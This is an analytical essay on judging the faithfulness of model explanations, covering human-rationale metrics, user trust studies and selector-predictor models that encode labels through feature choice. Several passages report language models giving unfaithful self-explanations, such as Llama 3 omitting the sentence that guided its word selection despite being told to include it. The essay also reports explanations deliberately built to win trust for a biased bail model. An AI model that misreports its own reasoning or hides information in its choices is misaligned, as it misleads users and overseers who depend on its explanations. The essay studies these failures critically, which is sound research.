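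The other common method needs no fresh opinions. People mark the words in a text that justify a label, and researchers count how many of those words the explanation also selected. Suppose people mark 10 words in a review, the explanation selects 8, and 6 coincide. Then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{6}{8}=0.75,\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{6}{10}=0.60,\qquad F_1=\frac{2\times0.75\times0.60}{0.75+0.60}\approx0.67$$

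Precision is the share of the explanation's words that people also marked, recall is the share of the words people marked that the explanation also includes, and F1 combines the two.

F1 makes no allowance for luck. Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, therefore prefer Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement:

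$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the share of words on which the two selections agree, including words that both leave out, and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the agreement we would expect if each selection had the same size as now but its words were picked at random. If the review has 20 words, the selections agree on 14 of them, so *p<sub>o</sub>* is 0.70, *p<sub>e</sub>* is 0.50 and kappa is 0.40. If it has 100 words, kappa rises to about 0.63, although F1 is still 0.67. Eight random words would include four of the marked ones on average in the short review, but fewer than one in the long review.

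All of these calculations take only two lists of words as input, one of which comes from people who have never seen the model run, and none of them uses the model itself. If we replaced the model with one that counts commas, every score would stay the same as long as the explainer returned the same 8 words.

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, suggests that the passages annotators highlighted for a hate-speech benchmark could serve as "ground-truth explanations". The term can mislead, because the highlights show which passages the annotators marked, not how a model reached its verdict. They may not even show how the annotators reached their own verdicts. For one of the sentiment datasets that Brandl and Eberle use, the annotators received the correct label in advance and marked the words that supported it, so they were justifying an answer someone else had chosen.

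### Why approval can't certify faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness evaluation should not involve human judgement. People can't judge whether an explanation matches a model's reasoning, because anyone who understood the model that well wouldn't need the explanation. For the same reason, nobody can supply correct explanations to grade against. Human annotations can't be used instead, since they show what a model should use, not necessarily what it does use. A good explainer must also account for the model's mistakes, and in those cases the annotations support a different answer from the one the model gave. Brandl and Eberle avoid this difficulty by requesting a rationale only when the model has answered correctly. That is reasonable in a study of plausibility, but it leaves out the cases a developer most wants explained.

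The first part of this argument needs a small qualification. A researcher who builds a model with a known rule, like the toy sentiment program, can judge whether explanations of it are faithful. But the researcher does so by knowing the rule, and would reach the same verdict however silly the explanation looked. The argument still rules out judging faithfulness from the explanation alone.

Jacovi and Goldberg also reject judging faithfulness by whether people do their work better with explanations than without them. In their thought experiment, a system explains a text model's answers by highlighting parts of the text. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users do better because they trust the answers with the more sensible highlights, even though the highlights don't show how the model reached its answers.

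Suppose the model gets 70 of 100 questions right. A user who accepts every answer is right 70 times, while one who rejects the answers with highlighted punctuation is right all 100 times. The highlights help users only by revealing whether the model is right. They never describe what the model did, because the system chose them at random.

Jacovi and Goldberg admit that the case is extreme, since the system would have to detect when the model was wrong. But a weaker link between how good an explanation looks and whether the answer is correct would also help users, and such links do occur. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports an experiment close to the imagined case. The participants were high-school graduates, who saw exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry that were meant to be too hard for them. Each judged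 eight answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Of the five groups of 25, one saw only the answers and another also saw an argument for each answer. These arguments came from a different model, DeepSeek V3, which had no part in producing the answers, so they were at best guesses at R1's reasons.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
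|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Argument in favour | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Summary of R1's reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| R1's full reasoning text | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

(The column for wrong answers follows from the other two.)

Palod and colleagues call the one-sided arguments and the reasoning texts persuasive but not informative. The table supports "persuasive" better than "not informative". People who read an argument in favour accepted more answers of both kinds, but the increase was 14 points for right answers and 5 for wrong ones. Of the answers accepted by the group with no explanation, 47.3% were wrong, the largest share in any group. With 25 people in a group, differences of a few points could easily be chance. Still, if V3's arguments did help, they did so without recording how R1 had worked, much like the highlights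 in the thought experiment.

The participants were also poor judges of where an explanation came from. They rated R1's own reasoning text and its summary as the least helpful for understanding how R1 had reached its answer. Researchers disagree about how faithful such texts are, but R1 had at least written them while producing its answer. Palod and colleagues also cite a study by Sharma and colleagues in which people who saw responses in isolation trusted those with unfaithful explanations as much as those with genuine ones.

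### Trust in models that people would reject

In some settings, misplaced approval matters more than a wrong exam answer. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested whether an explanation could lead people to trust a model they would reject if they could read it. They first asked 47 law students which features a model should use to decide who gets bail. The top features to leave out were race and gender, and the top features to include were previous time in jail and missed court dates. They then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the other two, and fitted three sets of if-then rules that imitated its predictions.

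Forty-one of the students each saw either the model or one set of rules, along with its rate of agreement with the model. They then said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail and missed court dates | Agreement with the model | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | used | not used | 100% | 9.1% |
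| Rules with all four features | used | used | 98.9% | 10% |
| Rules with none of the four | not used | not used | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rules with only the approved features | not used | used | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, so the difference between 70% and 88% may be only one or two people. The gap between the top two rows and the bottom two is much too wide to be explained that way. The students' written reasons fit the same pattern, since they were mostly about whether race and gender appeared.

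The students had read a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, and the rules agreed with the model about 98% of the time. They sensibly checked whether the listed features were acceptable, but nothing they were shown revealed that the model used others. The study has two limitations. Its rules described the whole model, whereas a feature-selection explanation concerns one prediction, and Lakkaraju and Bastani made the misleading rules on purpose. The study therefore shows that someone can win approval with misleading explanations, but not how often ordinary explainers mislead people by accident.

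A small follow-up suggests that letting people question the explainer could remedy this. Six other students could ask questions, such as how the model treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted the model. Six people are weak evidence, but asking about race could reveal exactly the information that the misleading rules left out, which the students could not have learned from the rules alone.

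Professional training doesn't solve the problem. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, gave 11 data scientists a dataset on incomes, a trained model and one of two popular explanation tools. One was SHAP. The other displayed a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature, so its charts show the model's actual computation. Kaur and colleagues had built six common problems into the exercise. For example, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which made the model predict unusually high incomes at that age.

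On average, the participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One of them saw the spike at 38 and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." This participant was using the additive model, so the chart was faithful. The law students trusted a bad model because they could not see from the explanation what the model did, but this participant approved of the model even though its fault was visible in the chart.

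Kaur and colleagues followed this with a survey of 197 data scientists. About half saw normal charts, and the others saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. The rearrangement did not detectably change how reasonable people found the explanations or how ready they thought the model was for deployment (about two thirds of all participants rated it favourably). It did lower their confidence that the model was reasonable, so people noticed something odd and blamed the model, although only the charts differed between the two groups. Participants with more machine learning experience were less willing to deploy the model.

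Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, also told participants how faithful each explanation was. They showed 22 doctors and 22 computer science students images with a highlighted region that either made sense for the task or didn't. Next to each image was a score for how often a simple stand-in gave the same output as the model on slightly altered versions of the image. Strictly, this score measures fidelity near that image. The scores were extreme, such as 0.05 or 0.95. Participants then recommended or rejected the model on a scale from −2 to 2. The models were imaginary, so Han and colleagues could pair either kind of region with a high or low score.

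On chest x-rays, the doctors gave higher marks when the highlighted region made medical sense, by 1.81 points when the heat map's faithfulness score was high and by 1.11 when it was low. Only the difference at low scores looks like a mistake. If an accurate heat map shows that a model relied on the wrong part of the chest, a doctor should reject the model. But a heat map with a score of 0.05 is poor evidence about the model wherever the highlights fall. One doctor described the test as "whether the model looked at the relevant anatomy", which assumes that the heat map shows what the model relied on.

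The score had less influence. Raising it from low to high added 0.82 points when the region made sense and 0.11 when it didn't. Han and colleagues treat both results as non-significant, but the first came close to significance, with a *p*-value of 0.0026 against a threshold of 0.0014. (The paper prints the threshold as 0.0001, but its own calculation, 0.05/36, gives 0.0014, and its asterisks match that figure.) So the doctors may have given the score some weight.

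Han and colleagues also conclude that laypeople base their trust on faithfulness, but the evidence is thin. Only one of the four relevant tests was significant, and it came from doctors judging the sex of butterflies without instruction. The students looking at x-rays hardly responded to the score, with differences of 0.32 and 0.09. Even a clear result would have shown only that people without other knowledge use a faithfulness score they are given. None of the participants had to judge faithfulness for themselves, and outside the experiment nobody could have given them a reliable score.

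### Words that language models mark as their own reasons

After a current language model classifies a text, the user can ask it which words led to its decision. The reply is a feature-selection explanation that needs no separate explainer. It tends to be plausible, as we would expect from a model trained on enormous amounts of human writing. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) notes that people have sometimes judged such models' explanations to be better than those written by crowdworkers.

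Brandl and Eberle asked four small open-weight models to pick out words in this way and compared their choices with people's markings. On short English film reviews, kappa was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. On long news articles about forced labour, it ranged from 0.12 to 0.48, depending on which warning sign the model was looking for. Agreement was higher for excessive overtime, where a word like "hours" is a clear clue, than for abuse of a worker's vulnerability. On claims about climate change, kappa was only 0.12 to 0.24.

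The climate scores are low partly because people also disagree with one another, with an average kappa of only 0.36 among the three annotators of the climate texts. We also can't tell from the scores which models reported their decisions faithfully. A model that marked odd words may have misreported a sensible decision or accurately reported an odd one.

Some evidence suggests that plausibility and faithfulness go together here. *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (2024) found that the words models select to explain their own outputs resemble people's markings more than the words selected by analytic methods do. Both the models' and the people's selections also did well in a faithfulness test that removed words and checked how the model's output changed. The people who marked the words knew nothing about the model, so their success can't be due to insight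 into its reasoning. The paper concludes that the models' selections do well because they mimic human assessment.

This suggests that a plausible explanation is more likely to be faithful if we already have good reason to think that the model uses the same cues as people. For example, an accurate model of film reviews almost has to respond to words like "dreadful", as people do. But people often want an explanation because they suspect that the model uses some other cue, such as treating "sleeping" as a sign of contradiction. In that case, they doubt the assumption that makes plausibility informative.

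With self-explanations, it is also unclear what exactly a person would be approving. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that language models don't always give the same output twice and argues that a single run can't settle whether a self-explanation is faithful. People's explanations of their own choices have a similar problem. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* says that "plausibility is not source tracking" and cites experiments in which researchers secretly swapped the outcome of someone's choice, and the person then gave convincing reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

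### Explanations that people can use

Plausibility still matters. People need to be able to use an explanation, so one they can't make sense of has failed, however accurate it is. *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025) reports a study in which eight participants saw the words that a classifier relied on to spot fake reviews. All eight were confused, and they made up different reasons why words such as "Chicago" might matter.

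The researchers then had a language model propose broader patterns of language that might explain the words. All eight participants began to reason about those patterns, and seven of them accepted some and doubted others. This is a much better use of an explanation than trusting it blindly or being baffled by it. But the classifier supplied only the list of words. The account of why they matter, which is the part people found helpful, is the language model's conjecture. Somebody still has to test whether the classifier responds to the patterns.

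There is a sensible case for requiring plausibility as well as faithfulness. *From Plausible to Actionable* goes further and proposes judging self-explanations by whether people can act on them. That seems right for a tutor or a writing assistant, whose users mainly want good reasons for an answer. It works less well for a rejected loan applicant, because she can act on a plausible reason by paying off a debt that had nothing to do with the decision.

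People can also take part in a test whose result depends on the model. In forward simulation, which Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed, participants see an input and an explanation and try to predict the model's output. Schmidt and Biessmann (2019), in *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems*, measured the rate at which people's answers conveyed information about the model's predictions, which rewards speed as well as accuracy. They reported that this measure separated better explanation methods from worse ones, and that explanations more than doubled people's productivity in labelling tasks. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies forward simulation to feature weights put into words and to rationales that models write themselves.

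Forward simulation is an improvement on asking for approval. If the model gave different answers and the explanations stayed the same, people's predictions of its answers would get worse, but their ratings of the explanations might not change. The test needs a control group that sees only the input. Most people can tell whether a film review is favourable without help, so if the model is usually right, they will usually predict its answer. The cases where the model errs are the informative ones, because people then have to set aside their own answer and follow the explanation.

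Explanations can be unfaithful even if people predict the model's output from them perfectly. For example, an explainer could highlight a word of praise whenever the output is positive and a word of criticism whenever it is negative, regardless of which words the model used. People would predict the output almost every time but learn nothing about the model's reasons.

Correlated features cause the same trouble without any trick. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove this with two numbers, *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, that are always equal in the data. The model looks only at the second number and the explanation only at the first:

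$$B(x_1,x_2)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x_2\ge 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad\qquad E(x_1,x_2)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x_1\ge 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Anyone who follows *E* will predict *B* correctly on every case in the data. If *x*<sub>2</sub> is a feature that the model must not use, they will also wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use it.

Asking about inputs that aren't in the data can expose the error. With *x*<sub>1</sub> = 1 and *x*<sub>2</sub> = −1, the explanation predicts 1 but the model returns 0. Researchers call this version of the test counterfactual simulatability. *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) describes earlier work in which language models' own counterfactual explanations often misled people about the model.

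But somebody has to choose the altered inputs, and a set in which the two numbers always have the same sign would not reveal the error. A poor score is also hard to interpret. The data scientist who approved of the spike at age 38 had an exact chart of the model, so when people predict badly, the explanation may be unfaithful or they may have misread it.

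## Models that choose features first and predict second

If people can't tell from an explanation what a model did, one option is to build a model that predicts from the explanation alone. One network, the selector, picks a few features from the input. A second network, the predictor, receives only those features and gives the answer. The predictor can't have used a feature it never received, so the selection seems faithful by design.

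Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, describe the advantage of selecting features before predicting as certification of exclusion, which means that "any unselected input is guaranteed to have no contribution to prediction". *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) also says that this design ensures faithfulness. These claims are true of the predictor but false of the selector and predictor together, because the selector reads the entire input.

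### Training two networks on one objective

Tao Lei, Regina Barzilay and Tommi Jaakkola introduced an influential version of this design in 2016 and tested it on beer reviews. Their selector assigns each word a probability and passes the word to the predictor with that probability. The selector has no labels showing which words to choose and learns only from how close the predictor's rating comes to the reviewer's.

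L2X (2018) and INVASE (2019) use the same arrangement to explain images and medical records as well as text. Once trained, they are faster than LIME and SHAP because they explain a new input with a single pass through the selector, instead of running a model on many altered copies of the input.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, write the training objective for this family of methods as

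$$\max_{\beta,\,\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim q_\beta(s\mid x)}\Bigl[\log p_\theta\bigl(y\mid m(x,s)\bigr)-\lambda R(s)\Bigr]$$

Here *x* is an input and *y* its correct label. The selector *q*, with parameters β, takes *x* and produces a mask *s*, a string of ones and zeros that marks each feature as kept or hidden. The predictor *p*, with parameters θ, receives only the masked input *m(x, s)*. The logarithm is 0 if the predictor gives the correct label a probability of 1, and becomes more negative as that probability shrinks. *R(s)* penalizes the number of features kept, and λ scales the penalty. The two expectations average over the data and over the selector's random choice of masks. Training adjusts β and θ together.

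INVASE charges for every selected feature, while L2X sets a fixed limit of *k* features. For text, Liu and colleagues use a penalty with two parts:

$$\lambda_1\left|\frac{\text{words kept}}{\text{words in the text}}-\alpha\right|+\lambda_2\sum_{t\ge 2}\left|s_t-s_{t-1}\right|$$

The first part keeps the share of words selected near a target α, such as 10%. The second penalises each switch between kept and hidden words. In a 100-word review, selecting ten consecutive words from the middle creates two switches, while selecting ten scattered words creates twenty. This part therefore favours readable phrases.

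Both objectives reward short selections from which the predictor gets the label right. Neither has a term for how it gets the label right.

### A selection that works as a code

A clinic might use such a model to tell ten diseases apart from records with ten columns, with the diseases and columns each numbered from 1 to 10. The selector identifies disease 3 from a patient's whole record and selects column 3, which holds eye colour. The predictor has learned to output "disease 3" whenever it receives column 3, so it would produce the same output if the patient's eyes were a different colour. Its predictions are always right, but the model gives the doctor the patient's brown eyes as the basis of the diagnosis.

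The predictor received only the eye colour, but the selector made the diagnosis and passed it on through its choice of column, a process called encoding.

The training objective gives the code a higher score than a faithful selection. Suppose the diagnosis depends on two columns, temperature and white-cell count, and the objective subtracts λ for each selected column. In both cases the predictor is always right, so the logarithm is 0. The faithful selection scores −2λ and the code, which selects only one column, scores −λ, so the code scores higher for any positive λ.

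Lemma 1 of Jethani and colleagues shows how general this is. Let the input have *D* features and let there be *K* classes. Suppose that the input fully determines the label, that *K* is no larger than *D*, and that the penalty rises with every added feature. Then at the optimum of the joint objective, the selector picks at most one feature from any input. (The lemma also assumes that hidden features carry a special mark that no real value has, so the predictor can always tell which positions the selector kept.)

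The proof counts masks. If the selector may keep at most *J* features, the number of different masks it can send is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{J}\binom{D}{i}$$

Each mask can stand for one class, so the code works if there are at least *K* masks with at most *J* features. With *J* = 1 there are *D* + 1 masks, which is enough whenever *K* ≤ *D*. The two networks can then predict as well as any model could, and keeping more features would only increase the penalty. A 28 × 28 image of a handwritten digit has 785 masks with at most one pixel, and ten of them are enough to encode the digits.

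The problem remains when labels are uncertain even given the whole input, as most real labels are. A companion lemma shows that masks can also transmit probabilities. Encoding the risk of a disease to the nearest percentage point takes 101 different masks, and a record with 14 columns has 1 + 14 + 91 = 106 masks that select at most two columns, which is enough.

Lemma 1 describes the optimum, and training may stop well short of it. The selected feature can still be relevant under the lemma, since a single feature is sometimes enough to determine the prediction. But when a prediction depends on two or more features, the objective pushes the selector away from reporting them all.

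### Features that decide which other features matter

A doctor would be suspicious if a model selected eye colour to explain a diagnosis. Encoding, in which the choice of features itself signals the label, is harder to notice when the selected features are relevant but the selector has left out the feature that determined its choice.

Jethani and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts whether patients with chest pain will die. If troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, cardiac imaging shows how severe the disease is. If it is normal, the pain may have nothing to do with the heart, and a chest X-ray may be more informative. Troponin therefore determines which image matters, which makes it what Jethani and colleagues call a control flow feature.

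A selector can read the troponin value, use it to choose the appropriate image, and leave troponin out of the selected features. The predictor loses no information, because it receives a cardiac image only when troponin is abnormal. The explanation therefore includes a sensible image but omits the blood test that made it relevant.

Lemma 2 covers this case, assuming that the label comes from a decision tree in which each leaf uses a different set of features. The proof compares a selector that keeps all the features along the path through the tree with one that keeps only those at the leaf, omitting the control flow features that determine the path. Because each leaf has its own set, the predictor can identify the leaf from which features were selected. Both selectors therefore allow equally good predictions, but the second incurs a smaller penalty because it keeps fewer features.

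Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give an example with three fair coins, *a*, *b* and *c*, each landing 0 or 1. If *c* = 1, the label equals *a* 90% of the time and is the opposite otherwise. If *c* = 0, the label depends on *b* in the same way. A selector that keeps *a* when *c* = 1 and *b* when *c* = 0 lets the predictor be right 90% of the time, which is as good as seeing all three coins.

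But someone who knows only the value of *a* can guess the label correctly only 70% of the time. The guess is right in 90% of cases when the label follows *a* and in 50% when it follows *b*, and each happens half the time. The other 20 points come from knowing that the selector chose *a*.

Puli and colleagues turn this gap into a definition. A selection *S* with values *x<sub>S</sub>* encodes if

$$P(y\mid x_S,\ \text{the selector chose } S)\neq P(y\mid x_S)$$

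In words, a selection encodes when learning that the selector chose those features tells us more about the label than their values alone do. The definition covers both the eye-colour code and the missing troponin. A selection that doesn't encode can still be a poor explanation. For example, a selector that always returns the first word of a review can't encode anything, because its choice never varies, but the first word usually explains very little.

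### One pixel and 96% accuracy

Jethani and colleagues built an evaluator called EVAL-X to test whether real selectors encode information about the label in their choice of features. EVAL-X is a separate network trained to predict labels from inputs in which each feature is hidden at random with probability one half. Because these masks don't depend on the input, EVAL-X can learn only from the values of the features that remain. If a selection works well with its own predictor but badly with EVAL-X, the information was probably in which features were selected, not in their values.

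They tested four methods on the MNIST images of handwritten digits: L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and BASE-X. REAL-X is their own remedy. BASE-X is a control that uses the same optimisation technique as REAL-X but trains its selector and predictor jointly, as L2X and INVASE do. A network that received the full images was right 97.8% of the time.

| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of EVAL-X on the same selections |
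|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X reached 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel per image. With ten digits, 11.4% is barely better than guessing. The other joint methods didn't follow Lemma 1 as closely. BASE-X marked some 1s and 7s by selecting few or no pixels. INVASE selected much the same pixels for every digit, which Jethani and colleagues attribute to poor optimisation.

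For each method in the table, Jethani and colleagues chose the setting with the fewest features that kept accuracy within 5% of the full-image network. This rule favours codes, which need very few features. L2X might have done better under EVAL-X with 50 pixels than with one.

EVAL-X also has a weakness as an evaluator, because it practically never trained on an image with only one visible pixel. In training, each of the 784 pixels was kept with probability one half, so about 392 were visible, and the number was rarely far from that. Some of its failure could therefore be due to unfamiliar input. This hardly matters for L2X, since nobody could identify a digit from one pixel's brightness, but it makes the 50.3% and 56.9% harder to interpret. In a test with only 11 features, Jethani and colleagues could check EVAL-X by training a separate network for each of the 2,048 possible subsets, which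 is impossible with 784 pixels. EVAL-X scored the selections only slightly lower than those networks did.

The next test used 5,600 chest X-rays from a public collection, 2,776 showing an enlarged heart and the rest normal, split into 5,000 for training, 300 for validation and 300 for testing. The selectors picked blocks of pixels. Doctors diagnose this condition by comparing the width of the heart with that of the chest and by looking at the heart's outline, so a useful selection should show those edges. A network given the full images was right 78.0% of the time. L2X's predictor was right 75.0% of the time and BASE-X's 74.3%, but EVAL-X was right on only 54.0% of L2X's selections, 51.7% of BASE-X's and 52.3% of INVASE's. Always giving the same answer would be right about half the time.

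Two radiologists also ranked the four methods' selections for 50 of the test images by whether they contained enough information for a diagnosis. They saw the selections in random order and could rank them as tied. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, BASE-X 2.29, INVASE 2.85 and L2X 3.57.

By itself, the radiologists' ranking would show only which selections were plausible. But it agrees with the results from EVAL-X, a network trained on the images without being taught anatomy. If neither the radiologists nor EVAL-X can get the diagnosis from the selected blocks, the original predictor was probably getting it from somewhere else.

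### A predictor trained on random masks

REAL-X trains its predictor in the same way as EVAL-X, on randomly masked inputs:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\mathbb{E}_{r}\bigl[\log p_\theta\bigl(y\mid m(x,r)\bigr)\bigr]$$

The mask *r* is set by coin tosses, so the predictor's training doesn't depend on which features the selector chooses. The selector is still trained to maximise accuracy minus the penalty, but the two networks can't develop a shared code. Selecting eye colour wouldn't help, because this predictor has learned that eye colour is unrelated to disease.

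On three artificial datasets in which the sign of one feature determines which others matter, REAL-X always selected that feature, while L2X selected it in 24% to 62% of cases and INVASE in 38% to 47%. However, up to 10.7% of the features REAL-X selected were irrelevant, compared with at most 3.1% for INVASE. We should expect REAL-X to do well under EVAL-X, since the two share a training procedure.

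Puli and colleagues found that the remedy stops working when REAL-X can select very few features. They cut images into four patches, two of them coloured and two showing a cat or a dog. The colour of one patch determined which of the two animal patches the label described. When REAL-X could select only one patch, it always selected that animal patch and never the coloured patch that determined the choice. In a similar simulation, it did the same on at least 80% of inputs.

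The three coins show why. EVAL-X can score a selection by the average logarithm of the probability that the selected values give to the correct label, with higher scores being better:

| Selection | Encodes? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Always *a* | no | −0.61 |
| *a* or *b*, depending on *c* | yes | −0.44 |
| *c*, together with *a* or *b* as *c* dictates | no | −0.33 |

The selection that doesn't encode scores best here, and Puli and colleagues prove that no selection with the highest possible EVAL-X score encodes. But the selection that doesn't encode has two features. If only one is allowed, the selection that encodes scores best, and a selector trained to maximize this score will find it. Such limits are normal because people want short explanations.

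Puli and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from the EVAL-X score for any dependence between the label and the choice of features, given the features' values. They prove that for any pair of selections where one encodes and the other doesn't, a large enough penalty ranks the non-encoding selection higher. The penalty needed varies from pair to pair, so a fixed penalty may miss weak encoding. Estimating the dependence also requires additional networks, and their errors can give a non-encoding selection a bad score.

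They used the method on a language model, Llama 3, which had to judge short reviews and list the words behind its verdict. One review was "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow. That is it." Llama 3 selected only "hollow". When the second sentence instead told the reader to reverse the adjectives, Llama 3 selected only "resplendent". It clearly used the second sentence, but on more than 70% of the data it left that sentence out of its list, even though the prompt told it to include every word on which it had based its selection. This omission can occur without joint training with a predictor, because any explainer that reads the whole input and reports only part of it can leave out what guided its choice.

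Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, attacked EVAL-X. They ran a model on film reviews, then selected the words in each review most typical of the model's prediction in the training data, without checking which words the model had used. With ten words per review, EVAL-X was right 83.7% of the time, against 92.5% for the model itself, a gap too small to be flagged as a code under the threshold they had set. Selections of five words (77.6%) and one word (61.5%) were flagged. But an attacker who can query EVAL-X directly needs only one word, chosen because it makes EVAL-X give the desired prediction.

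I think Hsia and colleagues' selections differ in kind from the single pixel. Words typical of negative reviews are evidence that a review is negative, so EVAL-X can reasonably use them. But the selections are wrong as claims about the model, which EVAL-X does not examine.

### Separate training and the re-selection check

Another way to keep the selector and predictor from developing a shared code is to train them at different times. Sarthak Jain and colleagues did this for text in 2020. They computed an importance score for each word, kept the words that scored above a threshold, and trained the predictor on only those words. The selector is not trained to improve the predictor's accuracy, so training does not push it to encode the answer in its choice of words.

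A selector trained separately from the predictor can still reveal a review's label by accident. The selector reads the whole text, and if it chooses words differently for positive and negative reviews, a predictor trained on those words can learn the difference. Jethani and colleagues raise the same objection to tests that retrain a model after removing features. Separate stages also produce two models, and only the second, the predictor, is guaranteed to take the selected words as its input.

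Camburu and colleagues kept the jointly trained model of Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola and looked for individual reviews on which it hadn't encoded anything. Their illustration is a small program, whose code they call a handshake:

- If the text contains "very good", select "very" and return 1.
- Otherwise, if it contains "not good", select "not" and return 0.1.
- Otherwise, if it contains "good", select "good" and return 0.8.
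- Otherwise, select nothing and return 0.5.

On "The movie was very good" the program selects "very", although "good" mattered too. The check is to feed the selection back in. Given only the word "very", the program selects nothing and returns 0.5, which exposes the handshake. Writing *S(x)* for what the selector keeps from *x*, Camburu and colleagues claim that

$$S(S(x))=S(x)\;\Longrightarrow\;\text{no handshake in }x$$

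Beer reviews that failed the check were discarded: 15.9% for the model that rated appearance, 72.0% for aroma and 39.2% for mouthfeel. These percentages are upper limits on the handshakes the check can detect, because a review also fails if the selector merely drops a stray "the" the second time.

The proof has a gap, however. Camburu and colleagues start from the premise that if an unselected word matters through a handshake, removing that word changes the prediction. They then infer that if removing all the unselected words together changes nothing, none of them mattered. But removing several words can have no effect even though removing one of them does. For example, the program could have an extra line that selects "very" and returns 1 when the whole text is the single word "very". "The movie was very good" would then pass the check, because the program would still select "very" and return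 1 after all the other words were removed. Yet "good" matters, because removing it alone leaves "The movie was very", which gets 0.5.

To do this, a trained selector would need to behave oddly on one-word texts. Training neither encourages nor prevents this, since it uses only whole reviews. Passing the check is good evidence that the model would make the same prediction from the selected words alone, but it doesn't prove that the other words had no influence. The guarantee is therefore weaker than Camburu and colleagues say.

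### How a full stop becomes a reason

A code might seem to require some regularity in the data that the networks can exploit. Liu and colleagues argue that the selector can create one from nothing. They show a beer review with a positive rating for appearance from which the standard model selected only a full stop. (They admit to having cherry-picked it.)

Full stops appear in good and bad reviews alike, so their presence in a review doesn't help predict its rating. But the predictor receives only what the selector keeps. Suppose there are 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, all with full stops, and early in training the selector happens to keep the full stop in 60 of the positive reviews and 40 of the negative ones. Of the reviews whose full stop was kept, 60% are positive. The predictor learns this pattern and rewards the selector for keeping full stops in positive reviews, which strengthens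 the pattern.

To test how readily a predictor picks up such patterns, Liu and colleagues trained a selector to keep a random 10% of each review. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training data. A predictor trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same kind of fragments, so they contained little real sentiment. The first predictor did much worse on new reviews, which suggests that it had largely memorised chance patterns in the training set. The experiment shows how the process can begin, with a predictor that learns to rely on meaningless fragments and a selector that is then trained on that predictor's results. It doesn't demonstrate a working code between the two.

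Earlier researchers had noticed the symptom and called it degeneration. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* lists several of their remedies, including a third network that predicts from the words the selector left out. If that network does well, the selector has missed useful words. This would expose the problem in the full-stop example, since the rating can still be predicted from the rest of the review. It wouldn't help in the three-coin example, because once the selector has picked the coin that determines the label, the other two carry no information about it.

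Liu and colleagues add an attacker, a network that looks for selections from a positive review that make the predictor predict "negative", and the reverse. Genuine praise is hard to use this way, but every review contains full stops, so the attacker can use them to get either prediction. They then train the predictor to assign equal probability to both labels on whatever selections the attacker finds. They report better results than recent rival methods on six text and two graph datasets. The theory behind the attack assumes that the attacker can represent any selection rule, but a real network may fail to find a code that exists.

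### What the selection is faithful to

Liu and colleagues ask whether a selection that is faithful to the model's prediction is also faithful to the dataset. More generally, a selected word could be faithful to at least four things. Camburu and colleagues' program selects "very" from "The movie was very good", and we would judge that selection differently for each one.

The explanation is faithful to the predictor, which received "very" and returned 1. The architecture guarantees this kind of faithfulness for every input. As Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the commas showed, the guarantee covers what the predictor received but not how the predictor used it.

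"Very" is not a faithful explanation of the whole system, which includes the selector. If we delete "good", the score drops to 0.5, even though the predictor never received that word. People who ask why the program rated the review positively usually mean the whole program, so this failure matters most to them. The selector is an ordinary large network and may determine the prediction, so someone who adopts such a model hoping for the interpretable kind that Rudin recommends may not get it.

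A hospital that already has a diagnostic network could also train a selector and predictor to reproduce its outputs. Puli and colleagues say that the labels used to explain a model should come from that model rather than from the world. Even a selection free of encoding then shows only which features are enough to predict the earlier network's outputs. If features are correlated, the network may have used different ones. The design guarantees nothing about the earlier network, because neither the selector nor the predictor is part of it.

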